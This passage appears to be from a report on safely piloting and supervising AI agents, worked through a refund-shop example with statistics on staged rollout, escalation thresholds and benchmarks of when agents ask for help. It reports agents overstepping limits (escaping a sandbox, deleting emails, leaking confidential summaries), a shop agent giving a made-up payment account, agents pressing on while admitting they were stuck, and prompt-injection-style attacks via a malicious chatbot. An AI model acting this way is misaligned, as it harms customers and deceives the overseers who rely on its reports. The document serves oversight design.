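Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. In another of Wu and Gong's tasks, an agent reads a document meant for a business partner, then a confidential report, and finally emails the partner a summary of both. Reading either document is fine by itself. The five models broke the rule in 34 of 35 runs of such tasks. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise found that checking single actions was the easier part of the job. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes how two agent add-ons can be safe separately but together give an agent a forbidden set of powers.

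Refund limits have this weakness too, because an agent could pay out $1,200 as 24 refunds of $50. In nine of Stettler and colleagues' runs with an enforced limit, the agent paid $500 towards the $1,200 request. That was within the limit, but nobody had agreed to it.

The remedy is to write rules about totals and sequences. The shop could cap what one customer receives in a month without a clerk's approval. Stettler and colleagues tested a sequence rule, under which a customer had to decline an extension and then a credit before the agent could pay a refund. Without enforcement, agents with a plain list of tools paid too early in 9 of 30 runs. A check outside the model reduced this to zero, and a generic check worked as well as Skilder, so a shop need not buy a special product. It would still have to write the rules and their exceptions, which *ToolGuardian* found took the most effort.

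Tight limits can also make an agent much less useful. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) simulated a refund agent that proposed 847 actions in response to 200 requests. The system allowed 423, blocked 312 and sent 112 to a person, so half of the actions didn't go straight through. But some of the blocked actions were attempts to open customer records without authorisation, and blocking those didn't make the agent less useful.

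One reply is to let permissions change with the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that useful agents need authority that can change, and lists single-task credentials as one way to provide it. The refund agent could have access to one customer's order for the length of one conversation, which would let it do its job without being able to browse the database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more.

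Another is to measure the problems a limit causes for legitimate users. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging limits by wrong refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. When the researchers replayed the log from the simulation of 847 actions with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, 89 of the 312 blocked actions would have gone through. A shop could do the same with last month's requests and ask a clerk to judge the extra payments. If there were also 89 of these and the clerk would have approved 88, the limit is probably too low, but 20 refusals would be a good reason to keep it.

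## How should a pilot be staged, and how much evidence should each stage require?

An agent should start on recorded cases, move on to fake tools, then work alongside staff without acting, and only then handle real money and customers. The number of cases each stage needs depends on how many failures the deployer could tolerate at the next stage. For the refund shop, 300 refunds without a mistake are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that would get ten wrong every day still has about a one in twenty chance of producing such a run.

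### The six stages

The number and names of the stages vary, but a common sequence has six. The table applies these stages to the refund agent, whose owner is the head of customer service.

| Stage | What people look at | Who decides on promotion | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | Refund amounts and tool calls, over repeated runs | Technical lead | The same kind of case keeps failing |
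| Sandbox | Reactions to failed payments, missing records and hostile messages | Technical lead and security staff | Any attempt to get around a permission |
| Shadow mode | Disagreements with clerks | Owner | More errors than the clerks make |
| Live, every action approved | Proposals that clerks reject or correct | Owner | A proposed payment to a stranger's card |
| Live, small group | Audited refunds, complaints, total money paid | Owner and finance director | A serious error, or 4% of refunds wrong |
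| Wider release | The same measures, split by product and type of customer | Owner, at fixed review dates | The same limits, or a major change to the agent |

IMDA recommends testing before release whether the agent completes the task, follows policy (including asking for approval when it should), calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order, and handles errors. Software can check some of this exactly, such as whether the order number in a tool call matches the one in the complaint. A person or a second model has to judge the emails. Clerks' past decisions are an imperfect answer key, so someone should recheck them before they are used.

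Payments and emails aren't really sent in the sandbox, so testers can try things they wouldn't risk with customers. In one of IMDA's case studies, testers checked an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company, for leaks. They logged in through seven accounts with different access rights, asked indirect questions about four areas of the business, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. IMDA wants test environments to resemble the real one closely, but warns against giving agents early access to tools that affect the outside world. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, so the refund agent's sandbox shouldn't contain a working payment credential.

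Shadow mode tests the agent on today's requests. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 120 of 3,000 requests, some of those will be the clerks' mistakes. A second clerk can settle the disagreements in about two hours, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent. The second clerk should also read some of the requests where the agent and the first clerk agreed, in case both made the same mistake. Shadow mode can't show how customers would react to the agent, because they hear only from the clerks.

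When the agent goes live and clerks must approve every action, the shop should count errors in the agent's proposals. If clerks correct 6 of 200 proposals, the agent's error rate is at least 3%, even if no customer received a wrong refund. The rate may be higher because clerks can miss errors.

Starting with a small group limits losses but slows the collection of evidence. Suppose the agent may pay refunds of up to $50 by itself for 5% of customers. That is about 35 refunds a day, so the shop risks at most $1,750 a day but would need 86 days to reach 3,000 refunds. If it raised the share to 20% after the first 300 refunds, it would need about four weeks in total.

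Moving an agent back a stage should take much less evidence than moving it forward. A single payment to a stranger's card is enough to move it back, without waiting for a second.

### What does a run without failures show?

Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of getting each refund wrong, and each result is independent of the others. Its chance of getting *n* refunds right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

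**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The result, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is known as the rule of three.

| Refunds with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong refunds still possible at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 a day |
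| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be far lower than ten wrong refunds a day, but a clean run of 300 isn't enough evidence to know.

The owner can also use the rule in reverse to decide how long a stage should be:

**cases needed = 3 × actions per day ÷ failures per day the deployer could tolerate**

If the shop can tolerate one wrong refund a day, it needs 3,000 cases with no wrong refunds. If it can tolerate only one a month, it needs 90,000, which is three months of all its requests. For a failure that would end the business, no practical pilot could provide enough evidence, so the shop has to prevent it by limiting the agent's permissions.

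Requiring zero failures makes sense only for serious errors. An agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong will average about six mistakes in 300 and has only a 0.2% chance of making none. For ordinary errors, the owner should set a maximum rate and include any observed errors when calculating the upper bound. The bound is about 4.7/*n* with one failure and 6.3/*n* with two, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes roughly 300 cases with no failures, 470 with one, and 630 with two. An agent that makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 refunds has a measured rate of 2% and an upper bound of about 2.9%.

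By this standard, some thresholds in use are low. Malik's network-repair system sets minimums of 10 and 50 clean runs. Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (3/*n* slightly overestimates the limit when *n* is this small), and 50 with a rate of up to about 6%. These thresholds are easier to defend because the system automatically demotes a procedure that fails.

The shop should also set the number of cases before it starts. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 refunds without an error. If the team keeps rerunning the test on new cases, the agent has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts, even if it hasn't improved. The owner therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

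### Why can a good record mislead?

An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks eight times, and both succeed 90% of the time. The first might get 90 tasks right every time and 10 wrong every time. The second might have a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, so it would get only about 43 tasks right all eight times. The shop may be able to find what the first agent's 10 failed tasks have in common and give tasks like those to clerks. It can't do that with the second agent, whose mistakes could occur in any refund.

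Consistency matters more when customers can try again. If an agent wrongly pays a false claim on 1% of attempts, a customer who submits 20 versions of the claim has an 18% chance of getting the money. IMDA advises running the same tests several times, with small changes to the inputs, to find such inconsistency. The extra runs measure consistency but don't add independent cases, so 100 tasks repeated eight times shouldn't count as 800 cases in the rule of three.

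Real cases can be related too. Suppose 3,000 clean refunds came from 100 batches of faulty goods, with 30 complaints about each batch. If all refunds within a batch succeed or fail together, the shop has really run 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3%, not 0.1%. Usually the connection is looser. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

**n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With groups of 30 and an *r* of 0.2, the 3,000 refunds are worth about 440 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.7%.

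The bound also applies only to the conditions in which the shop collected the cases. If 30 of the 3,000 complaints were in Spanish, the shop has only 30 clean cases in that language, and the failure rate for Spanish complaints could still be 10%. A pilot in October can't include the Christmas returns. Summer Yue's tests on a small inbox were similarly poor evidence about her large one.

### What have real pilots found?

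GovTech began rolling out coding agents in October 2025 with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, and added Claude Code in April 2026. According to IMDA, GovTech used the restricted first phase to build central logging and test a controlled way of connecting agents to outside tools. The second phase, which was beginning in mid-2026, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to vendors and contractors.

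GovTech rolls out the outside tools separately from the agent. Its own developers get them first, starting with the design program Figma, and other agencies get them later. This is sensible because an untried tool goes first to the users GovTech knows best, even after the agent itself has reached a wider group.

The first phase revealed mainly practical problems, such as network settings that blocked the agents and a security setup that developers found too complicated. IMDA reports no error rates or target that the agents had to meet before the second phase. The rollout is good evidence that phases are workable and help staff find problems early, but we can't tell whether phasing would have kept an unreliable agent out of the second phase.

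Singapore and Google ran a more experimental pilot, which CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), an account by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, describes. It started in August 2025, lasted about four months, and tested computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen as a person would. They can do nearly anything a person can do with a browser, so a list of tools says little about their action-space. The partners chose three tasks with different levels of risk:

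- **Checking government websites:** the agent correctly identified dead pages, filler text and wrong addresses that testers had planted.
- **Testing chatbots for safety:** CSA judged that agents could do this reliably on a large scale, though not without errors. IMDA adds that the agent read the screen through screenshots and had trouble copying long replies accurately.
- **Helping people apply for social assistance:** the agent could guide applicants through complex forms. But when testers supplied irrelevant personal details to see whether it would leave them out, it often included them.

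The last result shows why people should read the agent's steps as well as the finished form. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes considered the extra details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. Both faults produce the same form, but they need different instructions to correct them.

The testers also looked for attacks specific to each task. An agent that tests chatbots has to read what they write, so an attacker could build a chatbot whose replies contain harmful instructions. In some of these tests, the agent visited whatever web address the chatbot gave it. A list of permitted sites would limit the damage, and it is much better to discover in a sandbox that the agent needs one.

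Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, first tested models on a simulated vending business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the month-long trial that followed, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's office. The customers were real, but the email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. After an employee questioned its discounts, it announced it would end them, then offered them again within days. A retest soon after the announcement would have made the problem look solved, so a deployer should monitor a corrected behavior for longer than the original mistake took to appear.

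Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a version of the shop with newer models, records of what each item had cost, and a procedure for checking prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. The shop expanded to New York and London, though Anthropic joked that it might not be ready because it could not yet reliably make a profit. Throughout, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

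Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI manager, partly to reduce giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, perhaps because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper. If Anthropic had based promotion on the number of discounts, the manager would have looked very successful. The refund shop should therefore track the total money it gives away, whatever the agent calls it.

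Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and instructions during the trial, which makes it hard to know what each change achieved. Employees also grew tired of trying to trick the agent, so fewer tricks succeeded partly because employees tried less often. Anthropic responded by giving the agent to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get free goods. A deployer that tests only with its own staff should likewise bring in new people before concluding that an agent is hard to fool.

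### Should autonomy grow in steps?

Giving an agent more freedom as its record improves is known as graduated autonomy. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, divide the process into four stages:

1. **Assisted agents:** people decide, with recommendations from the AI.
2. **Collaborative agents:** people and the AI share decisions and work.
3. **Supervised autonomy:** the AI works independently within a restricted environment, and people review what it does.
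4. **Full autonomy with human governance:** the AI works independently, and people set the policy and can audit the results.

The refund agent would be at the first stage while clerks approve every payment, and at the third when it pays small refunds alone and clerks audit a sample. The four stages describe only autonomy, but a pilot also has to control how many customers the agent serves and which tools it has, because raising the agent's payment limit from $50 to $500 can let it do more harm even if its autonomy stays the same.

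Cheng and colleagues compare this process to the development of self-driving cars. Early systems kept a set distance from the car ahead or helped the driver stay in lane, while the driver kept both hands on the wheel. Later ones could park or change lanes, and the driver could briefly stop steering but had to be ready to take over. Engineers used each step to find unusual cases, and drivers learned when they could rely on the car. Cheng and colleagues argue that skipping steps with agents would risk releasing them too early and losing public trust. They want measurable improvement before people reduce their supervision, but they don't set any thresholds, and the rule of three is one way to do so.

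The analogy supports gradual release better than the middle stages. A driver who isn't steering still has to watch the road there, and the developers in the studies by Dhanorkar and Park mostly didn't watch their agents work. A shop might do better to go straight from approving every refund to letting the agent pay small ones alone under a firm limit, skipping any stage that relies on a clerk to watch the agent. Driving is also a fairly stable task, while a refund agent can receive a new tool or a new model overnight. Cheng and colleagues expect agents to progress faster than cars because digital feedback is quicker and the physical risks are lower. That seems right for refunds, although faster feedback doesn't help with errors that customers report weeks later.

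A deployer can also require a minimum time before promotion. Anthropic has adopted such a rule for its own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), includes such speed limits among five principles for legislation. The Straits Times reports that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and it takes Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign of commercial pressure. Amodei says the company may lengthen its 14-day wait.

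A waiting period is easy to check, hard to shorten by choosing convenient test cases, and gives slow problems time to appear. But the amount of evidence it produces depends on how many requests the agent handles. In 14 days, the refund agent would handle 14,000 requests at full volume but only 490 in the small-group stage, where even a perfect record would leave an upper bound of about 0.6% on its error rate. A better rule for the shop would require both 3,000 refunds and enough weeks for most complaints to arrive. Anthropic has similarly combined a waiting period with a further condition, though for a different decision. It postponed the initial training of its next model to January and will postpone it further if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic will judge that progress itself, although it has invited outside evaluators to assess its models and practices.

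### Can tests cover everything an agent might do?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, or every way it might fail, because developers build agents to find their own steps. Even a simple agent that makes ten tool calls, choosing from three tools each time, has 59,049 possible sequences, before counting the different amounts, customers and emails. Mitchell and colleagues add that most deployers can't afford to test multi-step behaviour thoroughly.

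This is a strong objection to the claim that a pilot proves an agent safe, but a weaker one to using a pilot to estimate a failure rate. The rule of three requires a fair sample of the agent's future work, not a list of everything it could do, just as an opinion poll can estimate how people will vote without interviewing everyone. The refund shop can collect this sample with fairly little extra work, since clerks have to answer the requests anyway during shadow mode.

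But a sample of ordinary requests is a poor guide to failures that somebody causes on purpose. Three thousand honest customers may never produce the wording that an attacker finds and then uses repeatedly. Testers therefore have to search for such wording, as they did with the malicious chatbot in Singapore, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show how often the agent would fail. Most pilots are also too small to bound the rate of very rare accidents, which takes tens of thousands of cases. Limits on what the agent can do have to protect against both kinds of failure.

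A pilot can also help decide where people should focus their supervision. If nearly all the errors in shadow mode involve parcels with two tracking numbers, the shop can send those parcels to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest.

### When should the pilot start again?

Strictly speaking, a clean record applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. If the shop replaces the model after 3,000 clean refunds, the new version has no record. Restarting the pilot after every small edit would be impractical, though, and might discourage the shop from fixing known faults.

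IMDA suggests deciding in advance which events trigger a review. They include a new model or tool, a change in the business or the law, and a drop in performance. The depth of the review depends on the change: a lighter check for a small edit to the instructions, a full one for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for a change that affects high-stakes decisions. For the refund agent, this might mean:

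| Change | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | Recorded cases |
| New model | Recorded cases, then every later stage, with shorter live stages if the results match |
| New tool, such as one that issues store credit | Sandbox, then approval of every use of that tool |
| New country or product line | Shadow mode for those requests only |
| Higher payment limit | Approval of every refund above the old limit |

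The lighter check for changes to instructions is reasonable only if the recorded cases show that the edit had small effects. The length of an edit is a poor measure of its importance, since instructions and software made a large difference to the behaviour of OpenAI's model. IMDA also warns that small modifications can have larger effects as a system becomes more complex.

The shop can save much of the work by running the old and new agents on the same 1,000 recorded requests and asking a clerk to read only the cases where they differ. Reading 30 cases, for example, takes about half an hour. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, but the shop already has an estimate of those from the first pilot.

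Some changes, such as a supplier's update to the model, happen without the shop's knowledge. IMDA therefore recommends continuing to test after release. The shop could run 100 recorded cases every night and alert the owner if the answers change. This check would need a clerk only when the answers had changed, and the shop might notice a new model before its customers did.

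## When should a working agent stop and ask a person?

An agent should stop and ask when the loss a reviewer is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the review. Under plausible assumptions, the refund shop should have a person review refunds above about $286, and smaller ones that seem suspicious. It shouldn't rely on the agent alone to decide when to ask, because agents in 2026 tests often failed to notice that they lacked information they needed. Fixed rules and separate software should trigger most escalations, and the agent's own questions can add to them.

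### The steps of an escalation

Suppose a customer wants $420 back for a broken coffee machine. An escalation then has five steps:

1. **A trigger fires.** The payment tool receives a request above its limit.
2. **The software holds the payment.** The agent can work on other complaints in the meantime.
3. **A reviewer receives the case.** The clerk sees the proposed payment, the complaint, the order and the likely effect, including whether the shop could get the money back.
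4. **The reviewer decides within a set time.** The clerk can approve the payment, change it or refuse it.
5. **The software records the outcome.** The record shows who decided, when and why.

The payment system itself has to hold the payment until a person approves it. An instruction telling the agent to wait can get lost, as Summer Yue's did before OpenClaw deleted her emails.

Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, similarly recommends that each review request describe the action, give the agent's reasoning, assess the impact and include a history of what the agent has done so far. The history is probably more useful than the reasoning, because it shows what the agent actually did. The shop should take the order number and price in the request straight from its database, not from the agent's summary.

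AWS sorts an agent's actions into three tiers: those it takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. Notification comes too late to stop a payment, so the shop should use the middle tier only for actions it can reverse. AWS also recommends that software reject clear policy violations before they reach a person, which leaves reviewers with the ambiguous cases. The advice is sensible, but AWS offers no measurements to support it, and several steps require AWS products.

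An approval should cover only the exact action the clerk saw. If the clerk approves a $420 refund to the original card, the payment tool should reject a refund of $430, or one of $420 to another card. It should also check the order again before paying, since a colleague may have refunded the customer by phone while the case was waiting.

### What should happen if nobody answers?

If the first reviewer doesn't answer in time, the case should go to a second, and if that person doesn't answer either, the software should choose the outcome that is easiest to correct. AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely without a time limit. The shop might give the first clerk 30 minutes and a supervisor another 30. After that, the software would hold the refund overnight and email the customer to promise a decision the next day. The delay would lose the shop some goodwill, but it might never recover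 a refund paid by mistake.

Waiting for a person to answer is sometimes riskier than acting. If a bank's agent notices that a thief seems to be using a customer's card, waiting lets the thief keep spending. Blocking the card for an hour would be a better default, because the bank can easily unblock it.

Approving payments by default when nobody responds in time is dangerous. If silence counts as consent, the person is only on the loop by Baum and Laux's test, and every claim can go through when they are busy for an afternoon. A fraudster could cause the delay by sending hundreds of claims at once. Automatic refusal is safer for the shop but unfair to customers with good claims, who may never learn that nobody read them. The owner should therefore see how many cases run out of time each week, as well as how many are waiting.

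### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Refund example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on the kind of action | Any refund above $286 or to a different card | Easy to test, and the agent can't override it | Misses dangers nobody foresaw |
| Estimated risk | A score based on the amount, past claims and a recent change of address | Takes several facts into account | Depends on good data and sensible weights |
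| The agent's own uncertainty | Two refund policies seem to conflict | Can catch problems no rule describes | Fails when the agent is confidently wrong |
| Outside anomaly detection | Refunds for one product triple in an hour | Doesn't depend on the agent | Raises false alarms and may fire late |

A fixed rule is the best starting point for actions the shop already knows are dangerous, but it is crude. A $286 limit stops an obviously justified refund for a loyal customer's coffee machine and lets through an $80 refund to a thief.

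A risk estimate can separate these two cases. Ordinary software can calculate it from the shop's records, which is safer than asking the agent to rate each claim, because a dishonest customer can word a complaint to make the claim look routine.

An agent's uncertainty is a useful trigger for asking a person only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it gives itself an 80% chance of completing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker model keeps updating its estimated chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit outweighs the cost. In simulations, the method worked when the estimates were calibrated and failed when they weren't. The same condition applies when the helper is a person, because an overconfident agent won't ask for help on the tasks it gets wrong.

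Anomaly detection compares the agent's behaviour with a normal pattern. If errors are rare, most of its alarms will be false. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the shop's 20 wrong refunds each day, but also 5% of the 980 correct ones. That makes 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of the flagged refunds are wrong, which is still far more than the 2% a clerk would find by checking refunds at random. The detector also has to hold the payment while a person checks it. OpenAI and AISI both had systems that detected unusual activity, but only after the agents had acted.

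The triggers work best together, with any one able to hold a payment. The agent should be able to add an escalation but never cancel one.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the loss a reviewer would prevent with the cost of asking:

**escalate when p × d × L > c**

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss if the wrong action goes ahead, and *c* is the cost of the review and the delay.

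Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of the errors, and a review costs $4, say $3 for six minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour and $1 for keeping the customer waiting. If a wrong refund loses the whole amount, a review saves an average of 1.4% of the refund (0.02 × 0.7), so it is worthwhile for refunds above about $286. The expected saving is $5.88 for the $420 coffee machine but only $1.40 for a $100 kettle, so the shop would do better to issue the kettle refund without review and accept the occasional mistake.

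The threshold changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Review pays above |
|---|---|
| None | $286 |
| Warning signs raise the chance of error to 20% | $29 |
| Reviewers catch only 35% of errors | $571 |
| The shop later recovers half of each wrong refund | $571 |
| A quick check costs $0.70 in total | $50 |

The second row shows why to use more than one trigger. A $60 refund to a different card can need review more than a $250 refund that matches the order and the courier's record.

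The last row shows why the shop's earlier plan had clerks approve refunds from $50. Those were one-minute checks, which cost about 50 cents in wages and perhaps 20 cents in delay. A one-minute check will probably catch fewer errors than a six-minute one, though, and if the catch rate halves, the threshold doubles to $100. The shop could use both, with a quick check for ordinary refunds above $50 and a full investigation for large or suspicious ones.

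### What does the rule leave out?

The rule leaves out the cost of wrongly refusing correct refunds. Suppose reviewers refuse 2% of the correct refunds they see, and each refusal costs the shop $50 on average because some of these customers never return. That adds about 98 cents to the expected cost of a review (0.98 × 0.02 × $50) and raises the threshold from $286 to about $356. If reviewers refused 10% of correct refunds, the threshold would exceed $600. The shop can estimate the rate of wrong refusals from those it reverses after a complaint, although this misses customers who leave without complaining.

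It also treats each mistake as a separate event. A customer who tricks the agent into a $60 refund can repeat the trick, so letting the first one through may cost far more than $60. A review also has some value beyond the case itself, because a correction can lead the shop to fix the instructions and prevent many later errors.

Some losses are hard to price. The owner might prefer to pay $4 for certain than risk a small chance of a loss that closes the business, even if taking the chance would cost less on average. Where the law or a contract requires a person's decision, the agent has to ask regardless of the calculation.

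Finally, the rule treats *d* and *c* as fixed, but both depend on how many requests the reviewers get. Reviewers who see too many requests tend to approve them out of habit, which lowers *d*. Each new request also makes the others wait longer, which raises *c*.

### How many cases can reviewers handle?

If each escalated case takes six minutes to review, escalating 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily refund requests creates 50 cases and five hours of work, which one reviewer can handle. Escalating 20% creates 200 cases and 20 hours of work, enough to need three reviewers. Checking all 1,000 requests for a minute each would take less time, about 17 hours.

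Reviewers' time is well spent only if the trigger selects cases that are more likely than average to contain errors. A random sample of 50 cases would contain about one error. If a better trigger selected 50 cases containing ten errors, reviewers who catch 70% of errors would stop seven in the same five hours.

Waiting times grow much faster than workload. One clerk working ten hours can handle at most 100 cases. If cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at

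**6 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u)**

where *u* is the share of the clerk's time that the cases fill. With 50 cases a day, *u* is 0.5 and the average wait is six minutes. With 90 cases it is 54 minutes, and more than half of the cases would miss a 30-minute time limit. These are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty each morning would be shorter, but a clerk whose day is 90% full clearly has no room for a bad afternoon.

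An agent may also need a missing fact, such as the date a customer first reported a fault, rather than consent to a payment, and it can sometimes find that fact without asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can search the records, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

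Researchers found that an agent's uncertainty isn't enough to decide whether it should ask. An agent with plenty of other work may benefit from asking early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy. But each question also delays the answers to other agents' questions. The best question to answer first depends on all the others in the queue, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

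In one test setting, the missing fact is in the records 30% of the time, and a search finds it in 80% of those cases, so the first search has a 24% chance of success. If it fails, the fact probably isn't there, and a second search has only a 6% chance. When the search cost is high, even the first search isn't worthwhile for an agent considered alone, so all four agents in the test asked the person. A policy that counted the delay to the other agents averaged 3.6 searches and three questions, and its cost was 11% lower when the person was rarely available. There was no difference when the person was always available and the search cost was high.

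Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the same policy cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most urgent task first, and 29% less than searching once and then asking. Wang, Liu and Wang assume that every answer is correct and that the system has the true success rate for searches, so the savings would probably be smaller in practice. They also suggest letting the agent keep working after it asks and letting it withdraw a question once it has found the answer, neither of which requires any mathematics.

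### Can an agent ask at a chosen error rate?

A statistical method called conformal prediction lets a deployer choose how often an agent may be wrong, and have the agent ask for help as often as that requires. It turns the agent's probabilities into a shortlist of answers and limits how often the shortlist omits the right one. For refunds it would work like this:

1. Collect 99 past complaints for which a clerk has confirmed the right outcome: a full refund, a partial refund or none.
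2. Record the probability the agent gave to the right outcome in each.
3. To omit the right outcome at most 10% of the time, take the tenth-lowest of these 99 probabilities as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.25.
4. For a new complaint, shortlist every outcome to which the agent gives a probability of at least 0.25. If there is only one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person.

If the agent assigns a probability of 0.70 to a full refund, 0.20 to a partial one and 0.10 to none, it pays in full. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the shortlist contains two outcomes and a clerk decides.

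The method works because a new complaint of the same kind as the other 99 is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by the probability the agent gave to the right outcome. It therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest, whose shortlists omit the right outcome. This holds even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the shortlists longer, so the agent asks more often.

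The method entered this field through robotics. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan their actions with a language model. KnowNo consistently reached the task completion rate users had chosen, with 10% to 24% less human help than methods that gave no guarantee.

The guarantee limits omissions to 10% of all complaints, including those that go to a clerk. If the agent acts alone on 60 of every 100, all ten omissions could be among those 60, so one in six of its own decisions could be wrong. The shop would want a much lower limit, which means a lower cut-off and more questions. With 99 past cases, the lowest limit it can set is 1%.

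The limit also assumes that the person gives the right answer, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. If the clerk picks the wrong outcome in four of the other 40 cases, the total could reach 14 errors in 100. The limit further assumes that new complaints resemble the old ones, which would not be true of a product recall or a clever fraud. The method counts a wrong $5 refund and a wrong $5,000 refund as one error each, so the shop would need a separate rule for large amounts.

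### Do agents ask at the right moments?

In the tests published so far, agents mostly do not ask when they should. The most demanding test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), comes from Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI models. It has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or made unclear. One database task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agents could question a simulated person, which answered only questions about those details.

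The scores below are the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details supplied and then when it had to ask for them. The last two columns cover the database tasks.

| Model | Database tasks: all details / had to ask | Programming tasks: all details / had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 39% | 69% / 9% | 61% | 54% |
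| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 35% | 85% / 5% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 17% | 67% / 1% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 5% | 67% / 2% | 14% | 55% |

The models could do the work but didn't find out enough about what was required. The two GPT models rarely asked and carried on with wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more, but nearly two thirds of its questions on the database tasks missed the point. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as problems of alignment, Claude's reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, but it submitted an answer anyway. A deployer could use software that reads the agent's reasoning and holds the action whenever the agent describes itself as stuck, even if the agent doesn't ask.

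These scores exaggerate how often agents would fail in ordinary work. The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent had to close every gap to pass. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61% of the time will find all four in about 14% of attempts. Newer models have also replaced the four in the table. But the simulated person answered at once and never got tired of questions, which should have made asking easier than it is in an office.

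The gaps were also hard to see in advance. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the written description. A list of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of them.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PwC, 2026) studied when an answer is most useful to an agent. The researchers removed details from 84 tasks and supplied them at different points in the agent's work. In one set of short tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it halfway through raised it to only 44%. Missing inputs, such as which data to use, were still worth supplying somewhat later.

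Their conclusion that information about goals loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of a task is too general. It rests on 18 combinations of task and model, and in their programming tasks an answer that arrived 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. The safer lesson is to settle the goal before starting, but to ask late if necessary. Magentic-UI, a research tool that Cheng and colleagues describe, helps settle the goal early by having the user and the agent plan together before the agent acts.

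Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task was missing a detail. However, its questions didn't help much, and it completed 3% of the tasks, compared with 11% for Claude. The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that Claude's questions were better.

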